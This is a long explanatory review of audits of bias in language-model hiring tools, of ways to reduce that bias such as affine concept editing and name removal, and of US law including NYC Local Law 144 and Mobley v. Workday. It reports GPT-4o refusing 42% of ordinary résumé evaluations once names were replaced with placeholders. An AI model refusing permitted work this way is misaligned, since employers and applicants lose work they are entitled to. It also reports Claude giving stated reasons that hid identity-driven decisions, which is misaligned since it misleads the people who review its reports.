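When a model has to choose between equal candidates, the order in which they appear may affect its choice. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first applicant listed gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049 standard deviations. The margin of error on that comparison is wide, so list order mattered about as much as any demographic effect, and perhaps more. In an audit that always listed the white name first, this advantage could look like racial bias.

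Other models favour the end of the list. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared stronger and weaker résumés for jobs in India using four open models. All four chose the stronger résumé much more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it came last. Auditors therefore can't correct for position by subtracting a standard amount, and have to show each candidate in every position equally often.

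Uneven assignment of names to applications can create a false gap even without lists. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, new wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black names by 0.32 points relative to white names. The schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, while those with white names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01.

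### Callbacks and salaries

The clearest recent evidence of models favouring men concerns pay. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated salaries from these résumés in the role of either a regular recruiter or a senior personnel expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Differences by race varied much more from model to model.

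The paper is from November 2026, but its five models date from 2023 or 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5. The models' age doesn't explain the result, because Gao and colleagues found that two of them, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, gave women more callbacks.

A model can favour women for interviews and still assign them lower salaries. Lukk describes a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred candidates with female names but gave them lower average salaries than equally qualified men. The models compared candidates side by side when choosing between them but considered each one separately when setting salaries, so the difference in format may have contributed to the mixed result.

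The wording of the question may also affect the results. Keita and colleagues asked the models to "predict" a candidate's salary. Women earn less than men on average, so a model that had learned this could give a lower figure for a woman even if it did not rate her as less able. Its answer would then be a forecast based on past pay practice, like the hospital score that predicted cost. An employer who used it to set an offer would repeat the old pay gap in the new job.

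### Names and descriptions

The male and female versions each began with a name, an honorific such as "Mr." or "Mrs.", and pronouns, but they also described the applicant differently. Female versions might say "empathetic" and "people manager", while male versions might say "decisive" and "senior manager". The researchers chose these words to reflect stereotyped descriptions of women and men, but a recruiter could reasonably think that a senior manager earns more than a team lead.

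Keita and colleagues separated the two kinds of cue by crossing them on 300 résumés, so that some versions paired a woman's name with the male descriptions and others paired a man's name with the female descriptions. The table shows how much each kind of cue raised the salary estimate when the model acted as a regular recruiter. An asterisk marks a result that chance could explain.

| Model | Male name, honorific and pronouns | Male descriptions | Both together |
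|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

When the models acted as a senior expert, the male descriptions again raised all four models' estimates, but the name, honorific and pronouns made a clear difference only for Llama. The full gap of 0.98% to 2.82% therefore can't be treated as the effect of a name. For GPT-4o-mini, the male name line gave no detectable advantage.

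### Colleges as a cue

A college name can suggest race or sex as well as prestige. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) had 12 models score résumés from 1 to 10 against job descriptions. The researchers changed the applicants' names and replaced their colleges with Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges or lesser-known public ones. They report that newer models had largely lost their bias by race and sex, but that scores still varied with the college. In Llama 3.1, for example, the college affected scores in 40% of occupations, up from 20% in Llama 3.

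Most of these effects were tiny in the newer models. When scores were averaged over groups of occupations, graduates of historically Black or women's colleges scored within 0.04 points of Ivy League graduates in Llama 3.1 and within 0.01 points in GPT-4o. Some older models showed larger effects, though not always in the expected direction. The first Llama model gave graduates of historically Black colleges up to 0.46 points more than Ivy League graduates.

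The comparison with the Ivy League also mixes prestige with race and sex. If a model scores a Harvard graduate above a Spelman graduate, it may be responding to Harvard's reputation, to Spelman's history as a college for Black women, or to both. A better test would compare Spelman with an equally selective college that mostly educates white students.

Iso and colleagues also found no clear bias by race or sex in GPT-3.5, which seems to contradict Gao and colleagues. But the statistical method Iso and colleagues used sets weak effects to exactly zero, so a zero may mean only that an effect was small. The names they gave applicants were also poor signals of race and sex. The names for Black applicants were Zulu and Ghanaian, and the published list has Joanna and Constance among the men and Benjamin among the women. Mixing up men's and women's names makes a difference by sex harder to detect,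 so this study is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 treated men and women alike.

### Japan and India

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models instructions in Japanese and 60 résumés in Japan's standard format. They gave every applicant the surname Sato and varied only the first name. On a scale from 1 to 10, women scored on average 0.162 points higher than men. Women also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although they hold only about 11% of managerial jobs in Japan.

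The result shows that a preference for women's names also occurs outside English. It is weaker evidence about actual Japanese applicants, because the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert American résumés into the Japanese format. Removing the names eliminated almost all of the difference, but this was inevitable because the male and female versions were then identical.

In India, Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with constitutionally protected castes and tribes with other surnames, and found no significant effect on scores or shortlisting in any of their four models. Single cases could still look alarming, as when GPT-OSS-120B gave one résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. But the researchers picked out such examples afterwards, and in others the applicant from the protected group scored higher. A newspaper that tried two names once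 could easily have reported bias in either direction.

### Comparing the same model across audits

Several models appear in more than one audit, which makes it possible to check whether the results really conflict.

| Model | Attribute | Callbacks in Gao and colleagues | Results elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Sex | Men favoured | Higher salaries for male versions in Keita and colleagues, but higher ratings for women in two audits from 2024 |
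| GPT-4o-mini | Sex | Women favoured | Higher salaries for male versions, but no clear effect of the name line, in Keita and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sex | Women favoured | Higher salaries for men, even from the name line alone, in Keita and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sex | No clear gap | Higher scores for women in Hoffstedde and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Sex | Women favoured | No clear difference in Hoffstedde and colleagues |
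| Qwen3.5-397B | Race | Black names favoured | Slightly higher ratings for Black names, possibly by chance, in Vohra and Ravikiran |

The conflict over GPT-4o-mini largely disappears once the descriptions are the same for both sexes. The results for Llama 3.1 8B do differ, but they don't contradict each other, because one concerns callbacks and the other salaries. An employer who used the model for both could interview slightly more women and then offer them slightly lower salaries.

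On race, Gao and colleagues disagree with Vohra and Ravikiran mainly about the size of the gap. Neither audit found a current model that clearly favours white names. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran's five models had an average callback gap of +0.2 points, with a margin of error from −0.2 to +0.5. That range excludes an average gap like the −1.04 points Gao and colleagues found for Qwen3.5-397B, the only model in both audits.

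The choice of applications may explain this. A name can change a yes to a no only if the application is close to the model's cut-off, and 12 profiles may include few that are. Even when Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, which lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72 to 59.5, the model still shortlisted every version. Adding realistic details about the employer can also produce gaps that short instructions do not, according to research that Keita and colleagues cite.

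Two audits of GPT-3.5 reached conflicting results, even though both changed applicants' names and had the model judge one applicant at a time. Gao and colleagues found that the model favoured white and male names, while Gaebler and colleagues found that it rated women and most minority applicants higher. The audits differed in the jobs, the amount of information about each applicant and the form of the answer, and may have used different versions of the model. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so the cause of the conflict is unknown.

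The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B also remain unexplained. Gemini showed no gap by sex in English callbacks but a clear preference for women in Japanese scores, while Llama showed roughly the reverse. If language or the form of the answer affected every model alike, both models' results should have shifted in the same direction. An employer can't assume that a model's English results will hold in another language, or that a change of language will affect another model the same way.

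## Reducing name and college bias in language models

If names change a language model's decisions, an employer can try telling the model to ignore them. Karvonen and Marks found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) that such instructions worked in simple tests but failed in more realistic ones. They asked eight models whether to interview people with real information technology résumés, and changed only the names and pronouns. Every request included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and two of the others also warned against favouring disadvantaged groups. When the rest of the request was short and generic, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

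Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates were now up to 12 points higher for Black or female candidates, though gaps by sex were generally smaller than gaps by race. Details about Meta produced race gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap grew from about 2 points to 11. These figures are averages across all four instructions, and the gap reached 15 points for some individual combinations of model, instruction and company.

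The models favoured Black and female candidates by about the same margin when the researchers deleted the passages praising diversity from the Meta careers page text, so those passages do not seem to explain the gaps. Details about General Motors and Palantir also shifted decisions towards these candidates.

The added details also made some models approve far fewer candidates. Mistral Small 24B approved 87% in the simple setting and 40% in a realistic one. When a model approves almost everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cut-off for a name to matter, so the simple tests may have hidden a preference the models already had. An employer who tests a model with a short, lenient request could miss it too.

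In their Japanese study, Hoffstedde and colleagues gave five models a similar instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name. Women's average advantage on the ten-point scale fell from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a change that chance could explain. Their advantage shrank by about a quarter with GPT-4o, but grew enough with Llama 3.3 70B to become statistically detectable. Another wording might have worked better, but an employer would have to run tests to find it.

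### Reasons that never mention race

A model's stated reasons do not reliably reveal bias. When Karvonen and Marks asked commercial models to give brief reasons before deciding, the race gap in the Meta test disappeared, but it returned when the models also had to be selective. The researchers searched the reasons by keyword and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender, even for the 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity.

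In one case, Claude read the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both times it noted a long career in government and the military and a résumé that needed polish. It recommended interviewing Williams despite these concerns and rejected Baker because of them. Either answer looks reasonable on its own. A model can change its answer by chance, so the evidence of bias is the gap of 10 to 11 points across all the résumés, not this one pair.

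### Editing a model's internal activations

Karvonen and Marks had more success with changing how a model represents race and sex. As a language model reads, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and recalculates the list at each of its many layers. Changing the race or sex that a text suggests often shifts these numbers in a fairly consistent direction. Affine concept editing removes most of that shift. For race, it works like this:

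1. Run the model on texts about white people and texts about Black people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction for race.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along the direction, and take the midpoint.
4. Whenever the model reads a résumé, move every activation along the direction to that midpoint.

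The researchers do the same for sex, and repeat the calculation at every layer. If **u** is the direction, *b* the midpoint and **v** an activation, the edited activation is

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the averages are (6, 8) for white people and (3, 4) for Black people. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie 10 and 5 units along it, and the midpoint is 7.5. Now suppose one résumé produces (10, 5) under a white name and (7, 1) under a Black name:

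- White name: (0.6 × 10) + (0.8 × 5) = 10, which is 2.5 too far. Subtracting 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (8.5, 3).
- Black name: (0.6 × 7) + (0.8 × 1) = 5, which is 2.5 short. Adding 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) also gives (8.5, 3).

The rest of the model now receives the same numbers under either name. It can still tell applicants apart, because a different résumé that had produced (14, 2) would now produce (12.5, 0).

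In practice the match is less exact, partly because a real name doesn't shift every activation by the average amount. Karvonen and Marks also divide each number in the difference by its standard deviation, so that numbers that vary a lot count for less. This adjustment did less damage to the Gemma-3 models' general knowledge, but it turns the direction away from the difference between the groups. If the standard deviations in the example were 1 and 2, the direction would follow (3, 2) instead of (3, 4), and about a third of the distance between the two versions would remain.

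### What the edit achieves and costs

The researchers calculated the directions from short invented scenarios, then applied them to real résumés in four open models. The interview gaps typically fell below 1 point and were always below 2.5 points. The table shows the effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on the share of all candidates each model approved in a realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after | Approval rate before | Approval rate after |
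|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Removing bias is unlikely to explain all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's approval rate, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in approval rates mainly to it. If the groups are the same size, closing a 12-point race gap only by approving more white candidates adds 6 points to the overall rate, and closing an equally large sex gap in the same way adds another 6. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general, so an employer would have to reset the cut-off.

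Moving activations to the midpoint also mattered, because a simpler edit that moves them to zero along the direction left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In the example, the simpler edit would have shifted the two versions by 10 and 5 units instead of 2.5 each.

The main practical limit is that the edit requires access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the ability to change its calculations as it runs. An employer can edit an open model this way but can only send requests to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. The companies that run those models could apply the edit themselves.

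Other results give reason for caution. Karvonen and Marks report that a related method, which Nguyen and Tan (2025) used on two small models, reduced racial bias by only about half and did not generalize well to differently worded requests. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested how much information about gender remains in Llama-2-7B's activations after editing. New classifiers identified the original gender 78.1% of the time from unedited activations and 93.8% of the time after an edit that matched group averages. That edit pushed activations towards the opposite gender instead of a midpoint, which can swap the two groups' positions and leave them just as easy to separate. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about affine concept editing. A more complex edit reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 63.3%, but the activations then revealed less about people's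 professions, which a recruiter needs to know.

### Colleges on résumés without names

Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names that listed membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which have mostly white students. With the details about Meta added, the open models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse. The gaps in this test and a second one, which used names and a strict selection rule, were as large as 7.6 points.

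The researchers limited differences in prestige and location by choosing colleges of broadly comparable standing in the same two cities, Washington and Atlanta. Any remaining difference in prestige would probably favor Georgetown and Emory, which usually rank higher, so prestige is unlikely to explain a preference for the other colleges. Morehouse is a men's college, so the comparison is not purely about race.

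The researchers' edit also shrank the college gap, even though they had calculated the edit's directions without using any colleges. This is their best evidence that race played a part. It is persuasive, but a direction calculated from two sets of texts can also capture other differences between them, such as assumptions about income.

### What remains after removing names

Removing names works with any model, including those an employer cannot edit. In the Japanese study, a program called OpenAI Privacy Filter replaced every candidate's name with a placeholder. This was bound to eliminate the gap between résumés that differed only in name. But GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés with placeholders, which Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute to a conflict with the model's safety filter. An employer would have to ensure that such refusals did not count as rejections.

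Real résumés contain many other clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or white men and women. Models could identify the intended group almost perfectly. Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, raising Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score from 0.13 with no clues to about 0.97. Identifying sex took several weaker clues. The model's score for sex was 0.47 with languages alone and rose to 0.77, 0.86 and 0.98 as activities, volunteering and hobbies were added in turn.

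The clues also affected decisions. Across 18 models, Chinese and white candidates generally did better than Malay and Indian ones. When the models scored applicants one at a time, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. In head-to-head comparisons, run in both orders, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by an average of 6.5 points. Many recent audits that vary names have found an advantage for women, so removing names could take away that advantage while leaving women with a disadvantage that comes from hobbies and clubs.

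Some of these details may be relevant to the job. A robotics club suggests technical interest, and an employer in Singapore may value Mandarin even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it. Tan and colleagues reply that the groups ranked similarly for male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral jobs, and that the Chinese version won most often in four models even when only the language differed. Clubs are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the preference for the Chinese version could still reflect Mandarin's usefulness at work. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so ordinary résumés would probably produce smaller gaps.

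Asking for a short explanation did not reduce bias overall here either. The average gap between the most and least successful groups rose slightly, to 7.2 points, although it narrowed in some models and widened in others.

Deleting the name from a résumé does not remove the stereotyped descriptions that affected salary estimates in the experiment by Keita and colleagues, or a dialect that suggests the applicant's race. Employers could also delete hobbies without losing much useful information, but they often hire people for their languages, education and experience.

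### Averaging, fixed criteria and further training

Another option is to submit every application under the same set of names and average the scores. If an application scores 72 under one name and 78 under another, its final score is 75. No applicant gains an advantage from their name, because everyone is scored under the same ones. This avoids the placeholders that GPT-4o rejected, but it requires scoring each application several times and leaves other demographic clues in place.

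Averaging a model's judgments over different orders can also correct for list order. Four applicants can appear in 24 orders, but four rotations are enough to put each applicant in every position once. Averaging treats the applicants equally but doesn't make the model's judgments any better. If a model picks the stronger of two résumés 40% of the time when that résumé comes first and 90% when it comes second, the model is right only 65% of the time over both orders.

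Scoring applicants one at a time avoids order effects, and fixed criteria can make the scores easier to check. Roy and colleagues tested this kind of scoring by removing three required qualifications from résumés for 14 jobs. Depending on the model, scores out of 100 fell for 93% to 100% of the jobs, but shortlisting became less frequent for only 14% to 86%. When asked to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear, the models detected between 26% and 87% of the missing qualifications, so an employer would still have to check the completed list against the résumé.

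Fixed criteria do not necessarily stop a model from responding to names. Hoffstedde and colleagues had models score applicants on four set dimensions, including relevance to the role and professional experience, and women still received higher overall scores. Such broad dimensions leave more room for judgment than a list of specific qualifications does. Even with such a list, the final decision can depend on how the employer combines the qualifications.

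Fine-tuning (training an existing model further) could teach a model to give the same answer whatever the name. *DSO* (2025), a paper on models that process both images and text, argues for editing activations instead, because users can adjust the strength of an edit while the model is running, whereas fine-tuning builds in one balance between fairness and ability. This argument is about control and does not show that fine-tuning leaves more bias. A more serious concern is that training on names may not carry over to other clues. Earlier training on human ratings made OpenAI's models describe Black people more favourably but hardly changed how they described speakers of African American English.

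### People who follow biased recommendations

Many employers rely on human reviewers to catch a model's mistakes. In a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard on 528 people recruited online.

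Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which helped to disguise the purpose of the study and showed who was not paying attention. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to favour one group by two to one.

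Each participant did this four times, first without recommendations and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased ones. The researchers simulated the recommendations, taking the moderate level of bias from the three embedding models in Wilson and Caliskan's earlier audit. They also tested the reverse bias, which favoured the other group. The table covers 1,526 decisions and gives the chance that the recommendations, and then the participants, favoured white candidates.

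| Recommendations | High-paid jobs: recommendations | High-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: recommendations | Low-paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
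| Only the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants followed moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. But the experiment probably exaggerates how much recruiters would defer to recommendations, because the four main candidates were equally good and participants had no strong reason to reject a recommendation. Many real choices are between people with different strengths. Also, anyone who accepted both recommended candidates in the severe conditions had already favoured that group, whomever they chose third. Most participants had little hiring experience, although experience did not seem to affect the results.

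Before reading the résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. According to the university's summary, bias dropped 13% among people who took the test first, but the paper's evidence is weaker. In some comparisons, these participants' choices were about 13 points less in line with stereotypes. For example, they chose more Black candidates for high-paid jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices, so any benefit may have come from being reminded of stereotypes.

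Distrusting the recommendations only partly protected participants from bias. Those who called the recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by 4 points on average when severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, with white candidates recommended for high-paid jobs and others for low-paid ones. When the bias was reversed, they shifted by about 49 points. People may resist a bias they recognise but miss an unfamiliar one, which is a problem if newer models tend to favour women and Black applicants.

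Evidence from working recruiters is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya (2026) found that candidate lists recruiters made by searching a real recruitment platform's CV database were fairer by gender than lists from AI matching alone, and that more human deliberation led to fairer results. However, searching for candidates is a different task from approving a ready-made list, and Wilson and colleagues' participants had less than a minute per résumé. To make human review more effective, employers could have recruiters judge applications before seeing the model's choices.

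Reviewers can also treat equal scores unequally, which removing bias from the model would not correct. In preliminary results from *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* (Getahun, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a high AI score helped male candidates more than female ones, and participants' own attitudes to gender affected their ratings.

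## Discrimination law for automated decisions since 2023

The rules that American states and cities have adopted since 2023 mostly require employers to measure or disclose something, or to keep records. No American law requires an employer to edit a model's activations or average its scores over several names. An applicant who suspects discrimination usually still has to bring a claim under older law. Over the same period, the federal government has stopped enforcing disparate impact, the part of that older law easiest to apply to software.

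### New York City's bias audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest. The federal four-fifths guidelines do not require the combined categories. If a tool only gives scores, the auditor instead uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants.

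The scoring rate can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 54 from group A and 46 from group B score above the median. The impact ratio is 46/54, or 0.85. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are from group A, the impact ratio for interviews is 4/16, or 0.25, but the published audit would still give 0.85.

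According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*, auditors flag any ratio below 0.80. The law sets no minimum, however, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.30 may keep using the tool. The audit does not cover age or disability. It also does not test whether the scores predict good work, so a reader can't tell a justified disparity from an unjustified one. The racial comparison leaves out applicants who decline to state their race, because the city does not let auditors estimate it from surnames and addresses.

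An audit may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer selects 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and a second employer, with the same number of applicants from each group as the first, does the reverse. The pooled ratio of selection rates is then 1. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes Stanford research that likewise found a tool can pass an audit in aggregate while systematically screening out Black applicants.

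### Missing audits and weak enforcement

PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that researchers conducting an early compliance check looked for disclosures by 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or lets it override other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. An employer with a bad audit result therefore has a reason to decide that it never needed an audit, and outsiders cannot easily check that decision.

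In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, up to June 2025. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

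According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled most to find breaches by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants cannot complain about a tool they don't know exists, so enforcement that relies on complaints will tend to miss the employers that disclose the least.

The city has agreed to most of the recommendations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). A year of use could cost an employer more than $500,000, but only if the department discovers the violations. The New York City Council has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (*A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026).

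### A software vendor as an employer's agent

A major American lawsuit over hiring software relies on decades-old laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and got none. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

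Workday argued that the federal law against discrimination by employers did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it. The EEOC (2024) then filed a brief supporting him.

That July, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to proceed. Her reasoning, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), runs as follows:

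1. The laws on race, age and disability define "employer" to include any agent of an employer.
2. A company becomes an agent if employers hand it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants.
3. The laws make no exception for a company that performs the function with software.
4. Mobley plausibly alleged that employers had handed this function to Workday's tools.

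Most software companies would not qualify as agents. Lin wrote that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program plays no role in deciding whom to hire.

The judge also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out all graduates and former students of a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers who didn't know about the filter could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. This is the strongest argument for the theory that vendors can be liable, since a vendor may be the only party that knows how its model treats applicants from a particular college.

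Proxies are central to Mobley's own case. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, the historically Black men's college. Lin found it plausible that the tools could identify him as Black and over 40 from such details. She let the disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because he had alleged at most that Workday knew of the tools' effects, not that it intended them.

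At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The judge therefore allowed Mobley to try to prove his case without finding that Workday was an agent or that its tools were biased.

### The age-discrimination collective

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. People have to opt into this kind of group case, called a collective, whereas a class action normally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes a two-stage process. At the first stage, plausible allegations that the applicants are in a similar position are enough for preliminary certification. After the parties have exchanged evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to break up the group.

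Workday said it made no recommendations, so nobody could have been denied one. But its Candidate Skills Match tool compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" label could count as a denied recommendation even if a person made the final decision.

To win their age claim, the plaintiffs must prove that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. Workday could then defend itself by showing that the practice rested on a reasonable factor other than age. That is easier to prove than business necessity, the defence required for race and sex claims.

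In July 2025 Lin expanded the case to include applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In March 2026 she held that the age law lets job applicants as well as employees bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts have held the opposite. Their rulings do not bind judges in California, but the conflict gives Workday a substantial argument for a later appeal. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

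On 22 June 2026 she ruled on the claims that the plaintiffs had added. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, summarise the results:

- Claims under California law can proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. It does not matter that some applicants live elsewhere.
- One plaintiff can argue that the tools use proxies for illness, such as medical leave or work patterns consistent with treatment and recovery.
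- Another plaintiff cannot add a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, because she had not asked permission to add it.

As the law firm Duane Morris points out, this was not a final ruling on the merits. By early December 2026, no court had found Workday's tools discriminatory.

### Workday's motion to break up the collective

By September 2026 the plaintiffs were also seeking a class action, as Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports. Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the classes and one asking Lin to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments:

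- There is no evidence that the tools scored most of the people who joined.
- Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from Workday contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

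The first two arguments are serious because a group case needs a common practice. If the tools never scored someone's application, they cannot have caused the rejection. An average disparity across three differently built features could also arise when only one of them discriminates.

Comparing employers that use the features with those that don't gives weaker evidence than it seems, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Suppose employers without the features interview 8% of both older and younger applicants, while employers with them interview 4% of older applicants and 8% of younger ones. The features would have halved older applicants' chances of an interview, but the share of older applicants who get no interview would rise only from 92% to 96%. That difference would be hard to see in one person's list of applications. A useful test would compare the interview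 rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer, which requires knowing their ages.

Graduation dates could indicate age, so they might let a tool disadvantage older people, but they could also help prove that it did. In her 2025 order, Lin cited an earlier case against Google in which the parties had to work out how to use graduation dates to identify older applicants. This method would miss people who left the date off their résumés or graduated late.

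Workday denies discriminating and told HR Dive that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". This statement is relevant to intent but does not answer a claim of disparate impact. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC guidance on AI hiring tools that the agency had cited in support of Mobley is also gone.

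An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue under Title VII without the government's help. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips predicted that the federal government would bring few or no new cases of this kind and that states and private plaintiffs would bring more. But private suits are harder, because the EEOC can demand a company's records before suing, whereas Mobley had to get past a motion to dismiss before he could see any.

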